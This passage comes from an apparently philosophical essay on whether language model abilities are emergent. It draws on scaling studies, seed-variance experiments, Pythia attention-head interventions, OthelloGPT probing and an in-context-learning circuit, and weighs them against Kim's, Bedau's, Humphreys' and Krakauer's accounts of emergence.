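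### Smooth does not mean predictable

Wei and colleagues claimed that emergent abilities are sudden and unpredictable, and the mirage argument seemed to counter both claims. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

His later work makes this look optimistic. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests, using both finished models and checkpoints. They measured how closely the results on each question followed training computation. On one test of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer correlated above 0.75 with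 computation for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the options listed in the question and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. The rescaled figure also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which fluctuate separately. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, even though that score is continuous.

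A failed forecast is weak evidence that an ability appeared suddenly, because forecasts also fail in other ways. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). The rest included sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks on which performance got worse, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. One test of common-sense knowledge showed an orderly trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

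### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Most graphs of performance against scale show only one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size, using different random seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models able to handle the longer sums and others mostly failing, although all had the same design and training data.

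Suppose a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores zero, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average score climbs steadily from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one model of each size might well see scores of 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the third size. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the proportion of successful runs changed much more gradually. Depending on the random seeds, they could get either a smooth curve or an abrupt one.

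The runs still separated into two groups when Zhao and colleagues gave each answer a continuous score, the loss on its worst symbol, so exact-match scoring did not create the clusters. There was a real threshold between two and three layers of components, since models with two layers never succeeded at the longer sums and some with three did. But success became possible well before it became the usual outcome, so a curve based on single runs could easily put the threshold in the wrong place.

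Repeating a large model's full training hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in their final attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They did this 80 times for each mixture of further training data, which combined news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When the share of MMLU questions exceeded 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. The larger model had no group near zero at the 10% mixture.

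The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test showed that the results were very unlikely to form a single cluster. However, much of what the successful runs learned was how to give a valid answer rather than how to choose the right one. The effect of size is also less clear than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller model for two passes through the data and the larger one for five. Neither problem affects the main finding, which comes from models of the same size trained on the same data.

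Zhao and colleagues compare scales too, but they compare whole groups of runs instead of single models. Their comparison helps to explain why a survey of many models can look smooth. Berti and colleagues describe a survey in which Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. An average over so many models would probably look gradual even if each model had either learned a task or failed to.

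A single model may still acquire an ability abruptly during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not those seen in continuous measures within single training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly available models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next symbol stayed very low for much of a run, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually a gap of 1,000 training steps. The timing of this jump varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned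 the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

This training-time comparison suggests how the gradual and abrupt findings could both be true. If a model acquires an ability at a partly random point in training, it finishes with the ability only if that point comes before training stops. Larger models tend to reach that point sooner, so the proportion that finish with the ability rises gradually with size, even though each model acquires it suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues tested only a few simple tasks on small models, so this explanation may not apply to GPT-3's ability to add.

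### The whole and the sum of its parts

In the same interview with Stanford HAI, Schaeffer said that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This makes sense as a reply to people who had taken the graphs as such evidence. Wei and colleagues had traced their idea of emergence to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different*, about large systems and the particles that make them up. If the jumps come from the scoring, they are not evidence that language models are emergent in Anderson's sense.

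But even if the jumps were real, they would be poor evidence for this. If we test a series of tables, each a little heavier than the last, and pass only those that weigh more than 50 kilograms, the results jump from fail to pass. Yet every table weighs exactly as much as its top and legs together.

Smooth improvement with scale is also poor evidence against synchronic emergence. Suppose a clockmaker builds a series of clocks, each slightly more accurate than the last. We could not learn from this gradual improvement how the parts of any one clock work together to keep time, or whether someone who knew each part separately could have predicted that they would.

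Schaeffer and colleagues compared the outputs of separate models. The only parts in their calculation are the symbols of an answer, which are parts of a model's output and not of the model itself. Their experiments could show that a jump was an effect of scoring, but they never measured a model's components, so they could not have shown whether a model was greater than the sum of its parts.

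## Whether abilities arise from mechanisms in the components

To find out how components produce an ability, researchers have to look inside trained models, where they can read and change every number. Two recent papers give very different accounts of what emergence requires, and so of what researchers would need to find there.

### Two standards for emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve the word "emergence" for systems whose behaviour we can predict from a simpler description. Engineers can use large-scale quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking the position and momentum of each molecule. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, because once we know the quantities, facts about single molecules hardly improve the prediction. In a language model, the details to screen off are the weights and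 the activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes a text). The simpler description must also refer to something in the network that produces the behaviour.

A jump in scores alone does not meet this standard. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may work only once the programmer has added the last piece. Its performance then jumps, but nothing has emerged. A jump isn't necessary either, because a simpler description can become available gradually.

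Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two ways complex behaviour can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, it comes from many simple components that follow simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its silicon and oxygen atoms to do so. "Knowledge-in" emergence occurs in systems that absorb structure from a complex environment, such as brains, economies and language models. Training adjusts each of a model's weights individually, so an impressive ability may only reflect structure learned from the training data. Krakauer and colleagues still allow emergence in such systems, but they require anyone who claims it to describe both the large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it.

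*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, could barely add for most of its training on some 4 trillion tokens. Its accuracy then rose from 2% to 37% during a short final phase on curated data, probably because that data contained more material resembling the tests. Although the change was abrupt and occurred within a single model, it probably had more to do with the data than with any reorganisation of the network.

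Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, sets a much weaker requirement for emergence. A network consists of neurons, simple units that each combine their inputs into one number. Havlík holds that a model's abilities are emergent, whether they appear smoothly or suddenly, because nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons. Even if developers had only ever built large models, with no small ones for comparison, the abilities would still have arisen from the neurons' interactions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes every ability of a neural network as emergent in this sense, since people design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure.

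Havlík holds that explaining the mechanism behind an ability does not make the ability less emergent, because emergence is the natural process by which parts jointly produce what none of them has alone. Krakauer and colleagues hold that a sufficiently simple mechanism is what would justify calling an ability emergent.

Havlík's standard is easy to meet. Even a clock, Broad's example of something that is not emergent, would meet it, because nobody could deduce from a single wheel that a clock keeps time. Havlík also makes the stronger claim that even a detailed description of every neuron's activity would not let us deduce how the network generalises. This is hard to accept if the description includes the connections between neurons, since the output for any prompt then follows by arithmetic. The claim is more plausible if it means that no derivation is shorter than the arithmetic itself,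 which is Bedau's idea.

### The Othello model

Krakauer and colleagues discuss one case that might meet their standard. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The games consisted of random legal moves, and the model received only lists of moves, never the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. The model had not simply memorised games, since a second model, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

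Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict a fact from a model's activations. The best probes were wrong about the state of a square 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations until the probe's output was a board with one square changed, and checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the new board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that cannot occur in legal play.

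The evidence that the board representation causes the predictions seems stronger than Krakauer and colleagues suggest when they call it weak. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler intervention that also changes the predicted moves, and concludes that the representation has a causal role. Such experiments can also give a negative result. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a network with a single layer, or stage of processing, encodes the board, but only deeper networks use this encoding to choose moves. However, Li and colleagues altered activations all the way to the final layer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the model's normal computation.

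Their more serious doubt comes from another group's conclusion that the model relies on a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a compact procedure. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this conclusion in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted short if-then rules to the 2,048 neurons in one layer, and the rules described 913 of them well. A typical neuron responds when a move to a certain square is legal because of the discs along one diagonal.

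Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons clearly matter, but other mechanisms must also contribute, because in most cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability.

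The Othello model therefore has a mechanism, but hundreds of local rules are not a simple description. The board is simpler, with 64 squares that can each be in one of three states, compared with the model's 25 million weights. The model may represent the board compactly but use a far less compact set of rules to compute and read that representation. Krakauer and colleagues leave open whether that is enough for emergence.

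### New attention patterns in Pythia

The Othello experiments examine a fully trained model, whereas Baherwani and colleagues studied when in training an ability first appears. Besides the repeated sequence of numbers, they tested whether Pythia models could complete a word that had occurred earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and identify which of two people a sentence should end with. They used one prompt per task and counted the ability as present once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability. The three further abilities appeared as abruptly as the first, and their timing varied in the same way.

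New attention patterns appeared at the same time. Before the change, the relevant heads in the number task spread their attention almost evenly over the sequence. Afterwards, one head attended to the preceding symbol at each position and another to the symbol the model needed to copy. Together, these heads allow the model to find the last place the current number occurred and repeat what followed it. In the task about two people, a head that had attended heavily to "John" shifted most of its attention to "Mary", the correct answer.

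To test whether these patterns cause the ability, Baherwani and colleagues ran the first checkpoint that had it and the one just before on the same prompt. They then replaced the attention pattern of one head in the earlier checkpoint with the pattern from the later one. After trying each head in turn, they inserted together the patterns of the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the right answer. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Inserting fewer patterns recovered less, so no single head was responsible.

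The experiment shows that the rest of the earlier checkpoint's network could already use the right attention patterns, but its heads did not yet produce them. The ability appeared suddenly because training added the last part of a mechanism that was otherwise largely in place. This resembles the unfinished program that Krakauer and colleagues describe, so on their view the abruptness would not count as emergence, although a simple account of the attention patterns might count.

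The experiment gives less evidence about how the rest of the mechanism developed, because it went back only one checkpoint. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports an intervention on a larger Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers used a probe to read an answer from the model's activations, then pushed the activations towards that answer. This corrected about 2% of the model's mistakes early in training and 67% late in training. But early checkpoints responded strongly when the researchers supplied the right answer, so they probably lacked the information rather than a way to express it.

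The same experiment is evidence about whether the ability depends on the model's parts. The earlier checkpoint's weights stayed fixed, but it gave the right answer when a few of its heads used patterns copied from the later checkpoint. Those patterns are therefore sufficient for the right answer, given the rest of the earlier network. Testing whether they are necessary would require removing them from the later checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint had not acquired the ability as a disposition, because the patterns came from the later checkpoint's processing of the same prompt, and a new prompt would require new ones.

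A mechanism for copying should also work on more than one prompt. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the analysis with several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. For a typical pair of prompts, about 23% of the heads in either set of 16 were in both, compared with 5% by chance. The figure ranged from 7% to 46% across training runs. The models thus reuse some heads across prompts, but a list of heads from one prompt does not yet describe the general ability.

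Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one task, each output depended on three of 16 binary inputs. The networks made no progress for long periods and then improved suddenly, each time because some attention heads had found the inputs for one more output. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct pattern from the start, the networks learned the task almost immediately. This supports the view that finding where to attend is the slow step. But the correct pattern in these tasks depends on fixed positions, whereas in language it usually depends on what the words are. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to models above a billion parameters or to more sophisticated abilities.

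### Evidence from larger models

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains example sentences with invented labels, followed by a new sentence that the model has to label. For example, the label might be "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. The model cannot have memorised the answer, and its weights do not change during the task.

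The mechanism that Gao and Gao describe has three main stages:

1. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", at the position of the label that follows it.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 heads in later layers look for labels with a matching class and copy them.
3. About two dozen other heads counteract a tendency to repeat the most recent label.

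Gao and Gao tested each stage by building pairs of prompts that differ in only one place and moving activations from one prompt to the other. When they replaced an example sentence with one from the other class, the model's preference for the right label fell by 2.87 on a logarithmic scale. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed that preference by only 0.08. In this task, the class therefore screens off the wording of the sentence, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of component in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, although different heads filled the roles in different models. Their account covers only simple labelling with up to 12 examples.

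These results concern how abilities depend on parts in finished models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied change over time by exchanging activations between models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes classified statements as true or false almost perfectly from the original models' activations, even when the statements contained a negation, yet several of the models answered questions about such statements badly. Post-training corrected this. From the middle layers onwards, exchanging the activations at the positions after the statement transferred the improvement from one checkpoint to the other. As in Pythia, much of what the new ability needed was already present before post-training. In one of the four models traced, however, the representation of the statement in the earlier layers also contributed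 strongly.

Other abilities may not have a part that researchers can insert so neatly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes similar exchanges for the digit carried in addition, which revealed no distinct new carrying component, though the test used only 15 pairs of problems. None of these studies repeats the Pythia experiment when an ability first appears in a model with billions of parameters, so the experiment's relevance to GPT-3's arithmetic remains a conjecture.

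### Mechanisms and functional reduction

To reduce a property on Kim's model, we define it by its causal role, find what plays that role, and explain how it does so. The first step is easy for an ability such as copying, because it is already a disposition to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. Baherwani and colleagues have done part of the second step by identifying heads whose attention patterns produce the right answer. Their account of the two heads in the number task begins the third step, but it does not explain what all 16 heads do or how later layers use the result.

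Gao and Gao come closer to a full reduction. In their analysis, the contributions of all the components add up almost exactly to the model's score for an answer. But only about 60% of the effect of switching the new sentence's class passes through the heads that look up the labels. The second step also has to be repeated for each model, because different models use different heads.

An incomplete reduction does not make an ability emergent in Kim's sense, because he asks what we could reduce in principle. The weights and the program determine every output, so if we define an ability by outputs, nothing else is left to explain. By this standard, copying and addition were never emergent in language models, even before anyone studied the models' internals. Kim would therefore take a complete mechanism as proof that an ability is not emergent, while Havlík thinks it makes no difference.

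### Deriving an ability from weights or from data

Havlík applies Bedau's idea to language models and concludes that we can derive their abilities only by training them. This conflates deriving what a model can do from its finished weights with deriving what it will become able to do from the training data, the initial weights and the training procedure.

Someone who has the finished weights can get a single answer by running the model, without repeating the training. The model takes a fixed number of steps for each token, such as the 36 layers in one of Gao and Gao's models. By contrast, nobody knew in advance how many steps the R pentomino would take to settle. But an ability covers a vast number of prompts. To derive it without running the model, we would need a shorter way to work out the general pattern of answers from the weights.

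Gao and Gao found part of such a route. A formula with a few constants for each head describes how strongly the head attends to matching labels. They fitted the constants on prompts with 12 examples, and the formula then correctly predicted attention on prompts with one example per class, though it failed on longer prompts. But they had to run the model to obtain the constants, so they did not derive the result from the weights alone. If researchers could calculate such constants from the weights and extend the method to the whole mechanism, the ability would not be weakly emergent relative to the weights.

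Training fits Bedau's definition more naturally. It repeatedly applies the same rule to a large collection of weights, with the data as an external condition. The only known way to learn when a particular Pythia model will begin to copy is to train it. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. This sensitivity makes a shortcut for predicting the details of a run unlikely, but does not rule one out.

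Less detailed outcomes are easier to forecast. All ten of the 410-million-parameter Pythia models learned to continue the number sequence, so we can reasonably expect an eleventh to do so. But this forecast is what Kim calls inductive prediction, because it relies on the results from the other ten. A derivation from the data would have to work for the first model anyone trained. An ability can be weakly emergent relative to the data even if someone later finds a short derivation from the weights.

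### The copy that was never trained

Humphreys requires a transformation, meaning a change in a thing's essential properties, and the members of his mob undergo one. The Pythia heads do so only if we count their weights among their essential properties, because training changes a head's weights but not the arithmetic it performs.

His other criterion, that a pattern must have grown through the right process, gives a different result. When an engineer copies a trained model's weights to a second computer, the copy can add numbers without any training on that computer. If the copy is like the bow-tie that somebody stamped on paper, the ability emerged in the original but not in the copy.

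One could object that the copy inherits the original's history, since its weights have their values only because of the training. On this view, copying is more like moving a model than making a new one. The objection has some force, because developers run many copies of the same weights and may delete the one they trained, and it would be odd if none of the models in use then had an emergent ability. But the carved stamp also gets its shape from the bow-tie that grew on the grid, and Humphreys still denies that the stamped shape is emergent. To avoid the odd result, he would have to treat the weights as one thing that persists through copying, but his argument is about particular instances.

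Hand-set weights avoid this complication. Gao and Gao built one version of their labelling mechanism by hand and also trained a small network that developed the same parts. If the two networks label sentences equally well, we can explain both abilities by their components, but only the trained network acquired its ability through learning. The Pythia checkpoint with inserted attention patterns is an intermediate case because training produced most of its mechanism and the researchers supplied the rest.

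Kim's test gives the same answer for the original and the copy, and so does Bedau's if we start from the finished weights. Researchers who had only the copy could repeat every experiment on its components and get the same results. But they could not find out whether the ability had appeared suddenly or gradually, because that would require the original's earlier checkpoints.
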